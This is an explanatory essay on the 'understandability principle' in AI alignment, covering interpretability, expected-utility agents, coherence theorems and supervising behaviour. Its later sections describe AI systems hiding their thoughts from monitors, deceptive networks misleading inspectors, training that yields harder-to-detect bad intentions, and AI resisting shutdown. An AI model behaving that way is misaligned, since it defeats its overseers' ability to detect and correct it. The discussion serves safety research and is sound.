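# The understandability principle in AI alignment

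## What the principle says and what it takes for granted

The understandability principle is a design principle in AI alignment which holds that the better people understand what goes on inside an AI system, the more likely they are to succeed in aligning it. The principle comes from a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. The page is only about 200 words long, and it leaves open how much understanding an aligned AI would require and what a developer should give up to get it.

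Alignment here means making an AI system so that running it has the results its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American AI researcher who wrote much of Arbital, gave a somewhat stricter definition in *AI alignment* (2015). He described the problem as how to develop advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world, with "good" standing in for ideas still under debate. He meant the word "alignment" to suggest pointing, as a rocket needs pointing once it is built. He thought "AI safety" a weaker name for the field, because engineers have no theory of bridge safety separate from their theory of building bridges. If making an AI good and making it work are one job, the people doing that job need to know how the AI works.

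Arbital's makers planned it as a successor to Wikipedia. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote for it between about 2015 and 2017, with Yudkowsky contributing about a quarter of a million words. The site never caught on, and *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives this as a likely reason the articles found fewer readers than they deserved. The project ended in 2017. In early 2025 the LessWrong team moved the public pages to the forum, as it explained in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

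The forum's partner in that work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) sets out MIRI's outlook in the years before Arbital. MIRI worried mainly that nobody knew how to build a self-improving AI "with known, stable preferences", and less that bad people would build one. The requirement that the preferences be known is already a good part of the understandability principle.

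### Why AI systems are hard to understand

Most of the AI systems at issue today are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using numerical settings, billions of them in a modern language model. No person chooses these settings. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts them in small steps so that the outputs score better. As a result, developers can read every number in the finished network without knowing what the numbers do together. For example, they may not know where the network stores a given fact or why it gave one answer rather than another.

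Many language models now also write out their reasoning in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this reasoning, but the same unexplained numbers generate it, so it may not match the computation that led to the answer.

Interpretability researchers examine a trained network's internals to work out what it is computing, and they have explained some small pieces. *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, a page on the website that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a small network whose odd method of addition people have worked out, and models that call 9.11 greater than 9.9, apparently because they treat the numbers as dates. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the same website, recounts how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz assured the US President in 2023 that "recent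 advancements" had resolved the opacity of AI models. Researchers at the leading laboratories who study the insides of models flatly rejected this. Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing for a position, but those researchers had every reason to announce a success if they had one.

### The page and its wording

Arbital's *Understandability principle* presents its idea as obvious but worth stating: "The more you understand what the heck is going on inside your AI", the better your chances of aligning it. According to LessWrong's copy of the page, Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the last edit on 7 March 2017. The page names no author. It refers to "the author(s) of this page" and mentions Yudkowsky in the third person, so it would be rash to attribute the sentence to him. He did write on the neighbouring principles, though, and his later remarks leave little doubt that he agreed with this one.

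Bensinger explained in 2021 that he and Soares preferred the word "understandability" to "transparency" because they did not want to sound as though they meant ordinary transparency work in machine learning. Understandability here is how well an AI's operators (the people who build, run and correct it) know what computations it performs and why. They might know this from interpretability research or because they designed the system that way.

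Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* gives a second, slightly broader version of the principle, which is that the more you understand, "the safer you are". For example, operators who discover that their AI is planning something terrible and then abandon the project are safer for having understood it, though they have not aligned anything.

Arbital uses "principle" for something people want in a broad sense for the whole AI and that has informed narrower proposals about particular parts. To add a principle to that list, contributors should have an idea that has informed more than one specific design proposal and that more than one person thinks is good. They may post other ideas under their own names as "proposed principles". Understandability meets this test, and helps motivate both passive transparency (being able to read an AI's thinking without the AI having to do anything) and giving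 an AI explicitly represented preferences, which somebody could find and inspect. The page lists the effability principle, a more specific and more controversial idea about insight into the deep structure of an AI's thinking, only as Yudkowsky's "proposed" principle. However, an idea can inform several designs and have several supporters without being true or very informative.

Three other principles stand beside it:

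1. The non-adversarial principle: never build a computation that tries to hurt us and then try to stop it from doing so.
2. The minimality principle: the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities like those of humans, should save the world with the smallest amount of the least dangerous thinking.
3. Separation from hyperexistential risk: an AI's design should lie far away from any design that could bring about something worse than death.

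### Three claims in one sentence

The principle is a sentence of the form "the more of this, the more of that", and readers can take such a sentence to mean quite different things. Some notation helps, though it does not come from Arbital. Let *p*(*u*, *x*) be the probability that alignment succeeds, where *u* is how much the operators understand about their AI and *x* is everything else that matters, such as the time available, the amount of testing and how powerful the AI is. Then there are at least three claims that someone who cites the principle could be making:

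1. The marginal claim: with *x* held fixed, *p* rises as *u* rises.
2. The priority claim: developers should put understanding ahead of other aims, because effort spent on *u* raises *p* by more than the same effort spent on *x*.
3. The necessity claim: for a sufficiently powerful AI, *p* is close to zero unless *u* passes some threshold, whatever the value of *x*.

Suppose a team has six months before it must release a model, and can spend them either studying the model's internals or testing its behaviour in many situations. The marginal claim implies that studying internals would do some good, but not that it would do more good than testing, which is what the team needs to know. The necessity claim doesn't settle the matter either. If the threshold exists and the team can reach it, the team should try. If the threshold exists but is decades away, the sensible conclusion is that nobody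 should build the AI yet, and the six months make no difference.

Arbital's page states the marginal claim. The phrase "design principle" slightly suggests the priority claim, since a design principle should guide design, but the page doesn't rank understanding against anything else. It describes the principle only as part of the motivation for certain subgoals.

Even Arbital's own principles would need some ranking. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, on LessWrong, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that contains an explicit representation of humanity's exact values, *V*. A single sign error could turn it into an AI that pursues −*V*, the worst outcome by human standards. He therefore advised against writing complete human values into an early AGI. Yet the understandability page singles out explicitly represented preferences as one of two subgoals. The two principles do not strictly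 contradict each other, because the operators could give the AI an explicit but limited goal and leave out the rest of human values. Still, the preferences that are easiest to inspect are not necessarily the safest to install, and a designer cannot tell from the marginal claim where to stop.

Yudkowsky himself came close to the necessity claim in March 2021. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had drafted a proposal for training GPT-3, then a leading language model, to give the best health advice it could when it might know more about medicine than its human trainers. Yudkowsky commented that GPT-3 had a lot of medical knowledge, but nobody knew where in the network it was or how to tell the network to apply it. If a superhuman AGI were still this opaque, he wrote, "we are all immediately dead".

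This is much stronger than anything on the 2017 page, and it would be a mistake to assume that the page implies it. The remark concerns only superhuman systems with a particular, very high degree of opacity, so it leaves room for an AI that people understand only in part. In the same set of comments, Yudkowsky called having some idea of what the system was thinking a good start, but denied that it was a complete solution.

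### The worry about applause lights

According to the page itself, the principle in its broadest sense applies so widely that it "may verge on being an applause light". An applause light is a statement that wins approval because nobody would deny it, and so gives no guidance. One way to detect such a statement is to reverse it. The reverse of the marginal claim is that the less operators know about their AI, the better their chances of aligning it, which is hard to imagine anyone defending as a general rule.

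The worry is fair for the marginal claim, which is obvious, but not for the priority and necessity claims, which reasonable people can deny. A developer might reject the priority claim because they think testing deserves most of the budget, or the necessity claim because they think a superhuman AI could be safe without anyone knowing how it works. Someone who cites the principle in an argument over what to build needs one of these stronger claims, and can't support it by pointing out that the marginal claim is obvious.

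### Who disputes the principle

The page says that, as far as its author or authors knew, the only people who had argued against the importance of understanding at least some of an AI's thought processes were those who rejected either the orthogonality thesis or the fragility of cosmopolitan value. It equates these people with those who deny that deliberate efforts to align AI are important at all.

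The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines it as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist pursuing any kind of goal. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly work towards, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, since the only difficulty in pursuing the goal comes from the goal itself.

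In the standard argument, aliens offer to pay us a million dollars for each paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would yield, or searching for plans that yield more. These are factual questions, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips could answer them equally well without being paid. Greater intelligence would not make the agent stop wanting paperclips, because it would judge any change to its goal by how many paperclips would result, and changing the goal would result in fewer.

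The thesis is about which agents are possible. It does not imply that anyone will build a paperclip maximiser or that all moral views are equally good. It matters for alignment because it means that people can build a well-meaning AI but can also fail, and that if they fail, the AI will not become well-meaning on its own.

The fragility thesis concerns what happens when they nearly succeed. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that a future not shaped by detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". MIRI later compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the right person. Its other example is an alien species that shares almost all human values but is much less prone to boredom. The aliens might spend most of their computing power replaying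 one optimal experience with slightly different pixel colours, in which case the loss of a single component of human value would also remove almost everything else humans would care about.

The thesis is that value is fragile even from a cosmopolitan standpoint. The list of topics in Arbital's *AI alignment* describes this as a broad standpoint, from which beings can be worthwhile without being like us or easy for us to understand. The word "cosmopolitan" is there to address the objection that creatures unlike us might lead worthwhile lives that we are too parochial to appreciate.

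Rejecting either thesis would weaken the case for understanding. If intelligence brought good goals with it, developers would not need to worry about an AI's goals. If slightly wrong goals were nearly as good as the right ones, a rough idea of the goals would be enough. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, by a former MIRI researcher, partly fits this pattern. It rejects the orthogonality thesis, holding that intelligence and values are neither independent nor strictly tied together, and its author does not treat aligning superintelligence with human values as a priority. But this is a position on alignment in general and includes no argument against understanding itself.

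The page moves too quickly from rejecting a thesis to rejecting deliberate alignment work. A person who thinks value is sturdy may believe that many different outcomes would be good, but reaching one of them still takes deliberate work.

The bigger gap is that someone can accept both theses and still resist the principle in its stronger forms. One reason is time. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "probably" to whether intelligence is understandable in principle, but a person who expects superhuman AI within a few years, and a science of neural networks only after several decades, will not see pursuing that understanding as the best use of the remaining years. This person might even accept the necessity claim and conclude that superhuman AI should be delayed.

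Another reason is confidence in behavioural evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin, with good reason, for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts on the body. A developer might hold that enough testing, or a design that favours supervisability (making the AI's overall behaviour as checkable as possible), can justify trust in a system whose inner workings nobody has explained. There is serious doubt about whether the comparison with aspirin holds for an AI that could recognise a test, but that doubt is unrelated to orthogonality or fragility.

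The 2021 exchange is an example of a disagreement that did not depend on either thesis. Cotra said she was excited about transparency in language models, so she did not dispute the marginal claim. But she thought interpretability tools that resemble neuroscience were unlikely to scale to models whose concepts humans do not share. She preferred to keep researchers focused on getting good performance out of models that know more than the people supervising them.

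The last reason is that a competitor could agree with every premise and still decide that it can't accept the delay. The best evidence for this comes from MIRI, which argued for both theses. In 2013 MIRI expected that an AI with reliable goals would need a higher standard of "cleanness" throughout its design than a self-improving AI needs merely to get going. It warned that less careful projects would by default have an advantage too large for casual altruism to overcome. MIRI took this as a reason to give the careful project a head start, and later tried to develop more understandable AI itself.

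## What has to be understood: an AI's inner structure or its behaviour

Developers can already read every number in a neural network, so the understandability principle must concern a more useful kind of knowledge. In *Effability principle* (2017), Yudkowsky proposed that the more insight people have into "the deep structure of an AI's cognitive operations", the more likely they are to succeed in aligning it. Arbital's understandability page lists this as a "more controversial subthesis".

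Something is effable if people can put it into words. The operators of an effable AI could describe how the smaller pieces of its thinking relate to each other. For example, they might find the part of a chess program that counts the pieces on the board. They would have more of what Yudkowsky wanted if they also knew that the count feeds into an estimate of who is winning, and that the program chooses its moves by that estimate alone.

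### Separating goals from beliefs

Yudkowsky's example of such an insight is expected utility, the standard rule in decision theory for choosing under uncertainty. An agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions, has a probability function *P* for its beliefs about what each action would lead to. It also has a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action *a* is

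EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*. The agent takes whichever action has the highest total.

The formula separates what the agent believes from what it wants, and only the beliefs need to change when the agent learns something. Yudkowsky described an agent that tries to grab some cheese and discovers that the cheese is too high. Its beliefs about how to get cheese change, but it wants cheese as much as before.

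Some invented numbers illustrate this. Let cheese be worth 1 to the agent and no cheese 0. The agent believes that jumping will succeed with probability 0.7 and climbing with probability 0.4. Then

EU(jump) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
EU(climb) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

so it jumps. It misses, and lowers its estimate for jumping to 0.1. The expected utility of jumping falls to 0.1, climbing stays at 0.4, and the agent climbs. Its utilities are still 1 and 0.

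Operators who know about the split and can read both functions can confirm that the utilities did not change. They can compare the new estimate of 0.1 with how often jumps succeed, and correct it if it is wrong, without changing the goal. They can also predict that the agent will stop jumping once its estimate drops below 0.4.

Operators who lack the split see only an agent that jumped and then climbed, which more than one kind of agent would do. A second agent might keep the same beliefs after the failed jump but come to dislike jumping, so that cheese it gets by jumping is now worth only 1/7. Its expected utility for jumping is 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1, the same as the first agent's, so it climbs too. Suppose the shelf is then lowered so that both agents are certain a jump would succeed, while climbing stays at 0.4. The first agent jumps because 1 is more than 0.4, but the second still climbs because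 1/7 is less than 0.4. Somebody who had watched both agents only at the high shelf could not have seen this difference coming.

The split also shows how an AI can have fixed goals and still be intelligent. The cheese agent is one example. Another is a chess program with a fixed preference for winning, whose beliefs about which moves lead to a win are more accurate than any human's. Its operators can know what it is trying to do without knowing the best move. Yudkowsky said he had often met the opposite argument, that an AI must be able to change all its goals because otherwise it would repeat the same behaviour forever and be too stupid to matter. An agent also doesn't need a separate desire for knowledge to investigate the world, because knowledge helps with almost any goal.

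### Explicit preferences and Agent Foundations

If an AI's goals can be separated from its beliefs, developers can write the utility function themselves and store it where they can find it, while the AI learns its beliefs from experience. This is the reason for giving an AI explicitly represented preferences. If developers instead train a network only by reward, they choose what to reward and then have to guess which goals it learned.

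Yudkowsky thought that someone might succeed at an enormous task using a big reinforcement learner (a system trained by rewarding what it does) without knowing what its preferences are or where they are stored, given enough monitoring, tripwires and restraint in what they attempted. He still thought it a bad idea to try in real life. He said the understandability principle "states (or rather hopes)" that a little more insight makes alignment a little likelier. However, he also suggested that if other ideas as basic as expected utility remain undiscovered, their absence might doom the whole project, which is closer to saying that understanding is necessary than that it helps a little.

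The search for such ideas motivated MIRI's Agent Foundations research. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reviews this work, which is also called highly reliable agent design. The formula above implicitly assumes an agent that stands outside the world it acts on and knows every deductive consequence of its beliefs. No real machine is like that, so MIRI's researchers studied, among other topics, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out.

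Yudkowsky thought this work had to start early because researchers need one idea before they can develop the next. If ten ideas take a year each and each depends on the last, the work takes ten years however many people a laboratory hires, whereas ten researchers could develop ten independent ideas in one year. Shallower work on alignment has fewer steps that must be done in order, so a developer can delay it with less harm.

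It is less clear how the finished research would help. Rice and Manheim distinguish two ambitions for a precise theory of agents. The first is to build at least one advanced AI that its makers understand well. The second, which is far harder, is to predict roughly what any AI will do, including an opaque one that somebody else has built. They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the second ambition, although critics sometimes attributed it to MIRI. But a theory that achieves only the first is useful only if the people building advanced AI agree to build it in a way they understand well.

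The critics they cite doubt even the first. Paul Christiano has said he expects the details of good reasoning to be "messy", in which case no clean theory of them exists. Daniel Dewey, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. I think Dewey's objection is harder to answer because it appeals to a track record. Expected utility did help people see through the argument about fixed goals, but that is a smaller achievement than finding the goals in a working AI.

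Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory himself, raised a different worry, that this kind of research might help people build more capable AI sooner, leaving less time for alignment. He gave this as a reason for stopping. The marginal claim assumes that everything else stays fixed, so his worry doesn't contradict it, but it is a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Whether a capable AI would have a utility function anyway

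Yudkowsky argued that if nobody writes a utility function into a sufficiently capable AI, it will probably end up with "something like a utility function anyway", and its developers won't know where it is. He thought it would be wiser to know what the function is and write it in on purpose. This was his answer to the objection that the split is irrelevant to modern AI systems because nobody writes utility functions into them.

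He based this on what he called coherence theorems. According to these, an agent that cannot be seen as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can sell it three swaps in a row, leaving it with its original drink and threepence less. On this argument, training an AI hard to avoid waste should remove such habits, and its remaining behaviour will look like maximising expected utility.

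*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) argues that none of the theorems cited to show that agents risk pursuing dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility has that conclusion. The best known, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and it doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

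Thornley attacks the axiom of Completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, and still prefer neither after someone adds a dollar to the egg. This is a gap in its preferences, since an indifferent agent would then choose the egg with the dollar. No utility function can represent this gap, because the album would need the same number as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, yet the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

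Thornley points out that this agent can avoid being exploited by a trader if it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, it might swap the egg and dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which would leave it a dollar poorer. The policy rules out the second swap, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and dollar it gave up, so the agent keeps the album. This never goes against its preferences, because it did not prefer the egg to the album. An agent can therefore have incomplete preferences and still waste nothing, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

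The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that the definition of a coherence theorem was odd, and that an English summary of a theorem never lists every assumption. Thornley answered that completeness is too important to leave out. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed only about whether people had been making a serious mistake.

Another philosopher, Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict an AI's behaviour. He finds the gap in the argument for a different axiom, continuity. An agent might pay a penny to avoid some outcome whether its chance is one in ten, one in a million or smaller still. This violates continuity and looks strange, but the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss. The two philosophers disagree about which step fails, but both deny that avoiding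 exploitation guarantees that an agent maximises expected utility.

Shah had earlier made a different objection, which would apply even if the theorems proved everything Yudkowsky hoped. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that exact history above all others. For example, a machine that types random letters maximises a function that gives 1 to the letters it typed and 0 to everything else. So we can't conclude that an AI has goals in the ordinary sense just because it maximises some utility function.

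Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted that Shah's argument was technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argued for a pressure towards goals. Such pressure is weaker than logical necessity, and it seems the right thing to argue about. When developers train an AI by rewarding results, a system that goes round in circles scores badly, and training tends to remove the habit. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to have goals, but it rests on how people build AI rather than on a theorem. Shah himself thinks there are plausible arguments, not based on coherence, for expecting AI to have goals.

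Bales separates the claim that an AI contains a utility function and calculates with it from the claim that the AI merely acts as if it did. The theorems concern only how an agent chooses, so at best they support the second claim. Yudkowsky's wording allowed for this, since he expected something like expected utility inside the AI, or at least in its behaviour as far as people could tell from outside. This distinction matters more for effability than any of those above, because operators who want to read an AI's goals need something inside it to read. It is up to people who study networks to find out whether a network trained by reward keeps its goals in one place or spreads them through millions of separate habits.

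The second half of Yudkowsky's argument has held up better in the dispute. He wrote that anyone who wants an AI without a stable utility function needs to know the theorems they are trying to defy. Thornley has since done roughly this in his work on the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful AI that lets people switch it off. Two theorems imply that, under conditions that look innocent, an agent will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, which makes their preferences deliberately incomplete. He found the idea by studying the structure of agents, as someone following the effability principle would.

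### The case for supervising behaviour

Yudkowsky called the supervisability principle the "chief rival" to effability. According to this principle, an AI's behaviour is the only thing about it that people can train by direct comparison with something they already know to be aligned, namely human behaviour. It therefore holds that developers should make the AI's behaviour match human behaviour as closely as possible, rather than seek fidelity in smaller pieces whose alignment nobody can test in the same way.

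Yudkowsky put this statement in quotation marks but credited it to nobody. His list of Arbital's alignment pages has no entry for supervisability among the principles, and effability is the only page under understandability. We therefore know the supervisability principle from a few lines by Yudkowsky, who preferred the alternative, and a supporter might have made a better case for it.

Yudkowsky said that both principles make it important to understand certain facts about an AI as well as possible, but that they differ over which facts should come first. With the cheese agent, a supporter of supervisability would put a person in the same room and compare the person's behaviour with the agent's, while a supporter of effability would look up how much the agent values cheese.

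The main advantage of supervisability is that operators can compare an AI's behaviour with that of a person doing the same task, such as fetching cheese. Operators who read an AI's utility function have no correct one to check it against, because nobody has managed to write down what humans value. They also have to trust that whatever the AI has labelled "cheese" is cheese, which is a matter of conceptual legibility. Comparing behaviour works whether or not the AI has a utility function, so supervisability doesn't depend on the outcome of the argument over coherence. Operators do have to choose the people for the comparison carefully, because many people lie and steal.

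This comparison has two limits. First, it covers only the situations in which someone makes it. The two agents above behave identically at the high shelf, so a thousand more trials there would not tell them apart. Second, the comparison takes human behaviour as its standard. A chess program that copied human moves exactly would play like a human. To get better play, developers have to judge its moves by something else, such as whether it wins. Such judgments are easy in chess but hard in economic policy, where a person may not be able to tell a good plan from one that only looks good. The Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth* describes Christiano's early research on this problem, in which he studied how operators could measure whether machines do what humans want even after the machines surpass them.

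Effability would look much more practical if researchers found a distinct part of a capable AI that held its goals, and could change that part and see the AI pursue something else with its beliefs intact. There would be less need to look inside if AI systems that matched good human behaviour in testing kept doing so in situations very unlike the tests. The choice between the two approaches also depends on the kind of work and the time available. Supervision is most convincing for tasks that people can do or at least judge. A developer can begin comparing behaviour this week, whereas a serial research programme that starts late may finish too late for the AI it was meant for.

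Few developers would have to choose between understanding an AI's inner structure and understanding its behaviour, and understanding the structure can help them decide which behaviour to test. A developer who has never heard of expected utility might keep testing the cheese agent with the shelf at the same height. Knowing that a change of belief and a change of goal can look alike gives a developer a reason to lower the shelf.

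## How understanding is supposed to make an AI safer

Suppose the operators lower the shelf and discover that the cheese agent has come to dislike jumping. The discovery alone does not make the agent any safer. They still have to work out why it dislikes jumping, remove the dislike, and make sure it has really gone. In general, understanding an AI leads to a safer AI in four steps:

1. The operators see that something is wrong.
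2. They find the cause.
3. They fix the cause.
4. They can tell that the fix worked.

Operators who want to repair an AI by understanding it need all four steps, though Arbital doesn't lay them out this way. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time, provided the earlier ones did. The whole chain then succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If better tools raise the first step's success rate to 99%, the total rises only to 72%. If the operators can hardly ever tell whether a fix worked, so that the last step succeeds 10% of the time and the others still succeed 90% of the time, the total is 7%.

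In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, Yudkowsky cast doubt on several of these steps. He argued that operators may miss a problem because the AI's concepts are unlike theirs, or because it considers far more options than they can check. Graphs of where a network focuses its attention, he wrote, don't show whether it was planning to kill us. He added that even people who found such a plan might not be able to fix the problem, because knowing that a medium-strength AI is planning to kill us does not let us build a stronger one that isn't.

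The cause of a network's behaviour can be hard to find even when parts of the network are familiar. A commenter on *Transparency Trichotomy*, an essay about ways to make networks understandable, pointed out that researchers can recognise simple filters in a network but probably couldn't tell if those filters were wired together into a search algorithm.

Operators who get no further than the first step can still refuse to run the AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected that having some idea of the AI's thinking would give people "a couple of warning lights" before they went ahead anyway, perhaps because they were racing against competitors, and died. The warnings would stop working once the AI could hide both its thoughts and its intention to hide them. But he thought this would take more capability than fooling people who only watch what the AI does, which is a reason to inspect its thinking as well.

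### Passive and active transparency

How much operators can trust what they see depends on how they came to see it. This came up in the 2021 discussion of Cotra's draft, where Yudkowsky offered "clarity", "legibility" and "cognitive readability" as alternatives to Bensinger's "understandability". A commenter objected that all these words suggest a person with a magnifying glass reading off what is happening inside the machine. Cotra's goal was closer to getting GPT-3 to be frank with people.

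But being frank is something the AI does, and Yudkowsky wanted any new word to distinguish passive transparency from active transparency. He didn't define either term. Presumably, passive transparency means reading the AI's thinking without the AI doing anything to produce the reading, and active transparency means learning about its thinking through a process that is itself optimised. For example, looking up how much the cheese agent values jumping would be passive, while training it to give answers that people find satisfactory and then asking whether it likes jumping would be active. Yudkowsky called active transparency "much more shaky and potentially concealing of fatality". He thought passive transparency was cruder with the techniques of the time, which he regretted because it has far fewer ways to go wrong.

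He explained the danger more fully in 2022, in an online novel he was co-writing. Engineers in an imaginary civilisation list their principles for building a limited AI in a hurry. One principle, conceptual legibility, is that the AI should think, as far as possible, in concepts that have short descriptions in its operators' own terms. The operators could then inspect a plan and see what it meant. Otherwise the AI would have to explain a plan that no human can follow, and would do so by choosing words that put the operators' brains into a state that counts as "understanding".

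An AI that aims to satisfy its operators with its explanations is optimising their state of mind. Suppose an accurate explanation of a difficult plan would satisfy 30% of operators, and a simple but false one would satisfy 90%. The AI will choose the false one, even if it has no goal of harming anyone. Conceptual legibility avoids this problem, but Yudkowsky did not expect legibility to arise by itself. He thought the concepts inside GPT-3 were probably alien, so designers would have to build legibility in and might have to give up some ability to get it.

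Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, divided the subject differently, according to how developers get an understandable model. In his later essay *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, he describes three kinds:

- Inspection transparency: developers use tools to examine the trained model. For example, researchers identified 28 of the 64 features in the first layer of an image classifier as filters of a well-known type.
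- Training transparency: developers reward the model during training for being easy to understand.
- Architectural transparency: developers choose a type of model that is easier to understand to begin with, such as a decision tree.

None of these guarantees much on its own. *Transparency Trichotomy* points out that a decision tree may be easy to read with five variables but not with five million. The game-playing program MuZero has a component called a "value net", but nothing in its training ensures that this network calculates only the value of a position.

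Hubinger guessed that inspection and training transparency were mostly active in Yudkowsky's sense, and that architectural transparency was mostly passive. Calling inspection active makes more sense if the distinction depends on whether anything has influenced what the inspector sees, since examining a finished network does not require the network to do anything. A deceptive network could arrange its internals to mislead an inspector. If the architecture made every possible network readable, it would not matter which one training produced. Hubinger liked the idea of such a guarantee but mostly expected to do without it.

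### Giving the operators less to catch

Two of Arbital's other principles would make an AI's thoughts easier to read, or make reading them less necessary. This connection is partly an inference, because Arbital presents both principles as ways to avoid danger, not as ways to understand an AI.

The minimality principle prioritizes reducing dangerous thinking over reducing the number of risky-looking physical steps, and it applies inside the AI as well as to its overall plan. Searching every field of knowledge at once for ways to reach a goal is a dangerous kind of thinking, though the AI may sometimes need it. Most searches should therefore stay within one field. Searches across all fields should be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to approve each one and check the result before the AI continued.

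Suppose the operators can inspect 20 searches a day. If the AI makes 12 cross-domain searches and its design marks them, the operators can inspect them all. If the 12 lie unmarked among 10,000 routine searches and the operators pick 20 at random, the chance that they see even one is

1 − (10,000 / 10,012)²⁰ ≈ 2.4%

At that rate they would wait about six weeks, on average, to see their first, and by then the AI would have made about 500. Better interpretability tools would help them understand the searches they picked, but would not help them pick the right ones. But the marking has to be reliable, because operators who inspect every marked search and miss an unmarked one will be too confident.

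Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* holds that the operators and the AI should, by design, never come into conflict. If the plan is to let the AI look for an escape route and find none, the developers are relying on having thought of every route that a possibly superhuman search might find. They should build an AI that would not look for one, and add barriers only as a fallback. Similarly, engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts down, but they don't expect it to.

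A monitor that reads an AI's thoughts for signs of an escape plan would be another layer of containment. It works best on an AI that isn't hiding anything, so developers can't rely on it as their main defence against one that is. But it also helps with diagnosis. Arbital advises developers whose AI tries to escape to be astonished and to find out which of their assumptions failed, and they can do this much sooner if they can see the attempt forming.

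They may well need to, because nobody knows how to follow the non-adversarial principle completely. An AI can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so a general search for ways to fetch coffee tends to include a search for ways to stay switched on. Patching this problem in one place tends to make it reappear elsewhere.

### Training against bad thoughts

When the operators see a bad thought, an obvious fix is to train the AI not to have it. Yudkowsky's main objection, also from 2022, is that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

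Imagine 100 versions of an AI. Eighty have good intentions, 15 have bad intentions that a tool detects, and 5 have bad intentions that it misses. A developer who throws away the flagged versions keeps 85, of which 5 are bad, so the share of bad versions falls from 20% to about 6%. Another developer instead retrains the 15 flagged versions until the tool stops flagging them. Suppose 9 of these lose their bad intentions and 6 keep them but become harder to read. With the 5 the tool missed, 11 of the 100 versions are now bad. In both cases the tool no longer flags anything, so neither developer can use it to tell how many bad versions are left. The fourth step fails because both developers had already used the tool to carry out the third.

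In the 2021 discussion, Shah said the hope behind this kind of training is that if whoever gives the feedback can see how a model reasons, they can select models that get the right answer for the right reason. Cotra was wary of selecting models for looking good on the tools then available, and preferred to keep the tools free of optimisation pressure. Hubinger agreed that this would be ideal but thought the risk manageable. He argued that the training procedure is simple enough for a good overseer to mostly avoid being misled by its results. But if a model is actively trying to trick the tools, he said, "we've already lost", so he wanted to use the tools to steer training away from ever producing such a model.

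His reply depends on using the tools early, and on the training procedure being unlikely to produce a model that fools them. Hubinger later called tools "robust-to-training" if they would keep giving correct answers even when developers trained directly on their output. If such a tool showed that a model cared about gold coins, training the model until the tool no longer showed this would remove the interest in gold coins. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular tool is robust in this way.

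### What happened in experiments

Chains of thought offer a convenient test because people can read them without special tools. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including Hubinger and Shah, explain why this reasoning can be revealing. Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final output, so its reasoning may contain things that would lose it reward if they appeared in that output, such as an intention to misbehave. Such reasoning is close to passively transparent because the model writes it for its own use. If developers start to grade the reasoning, it becomes more like an explanation written to please. Korbak and colleagues warn that grading could make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model decides, though they think it might also make models reason more safely. They do not know how much pressure on the reasoning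 would be harmless.

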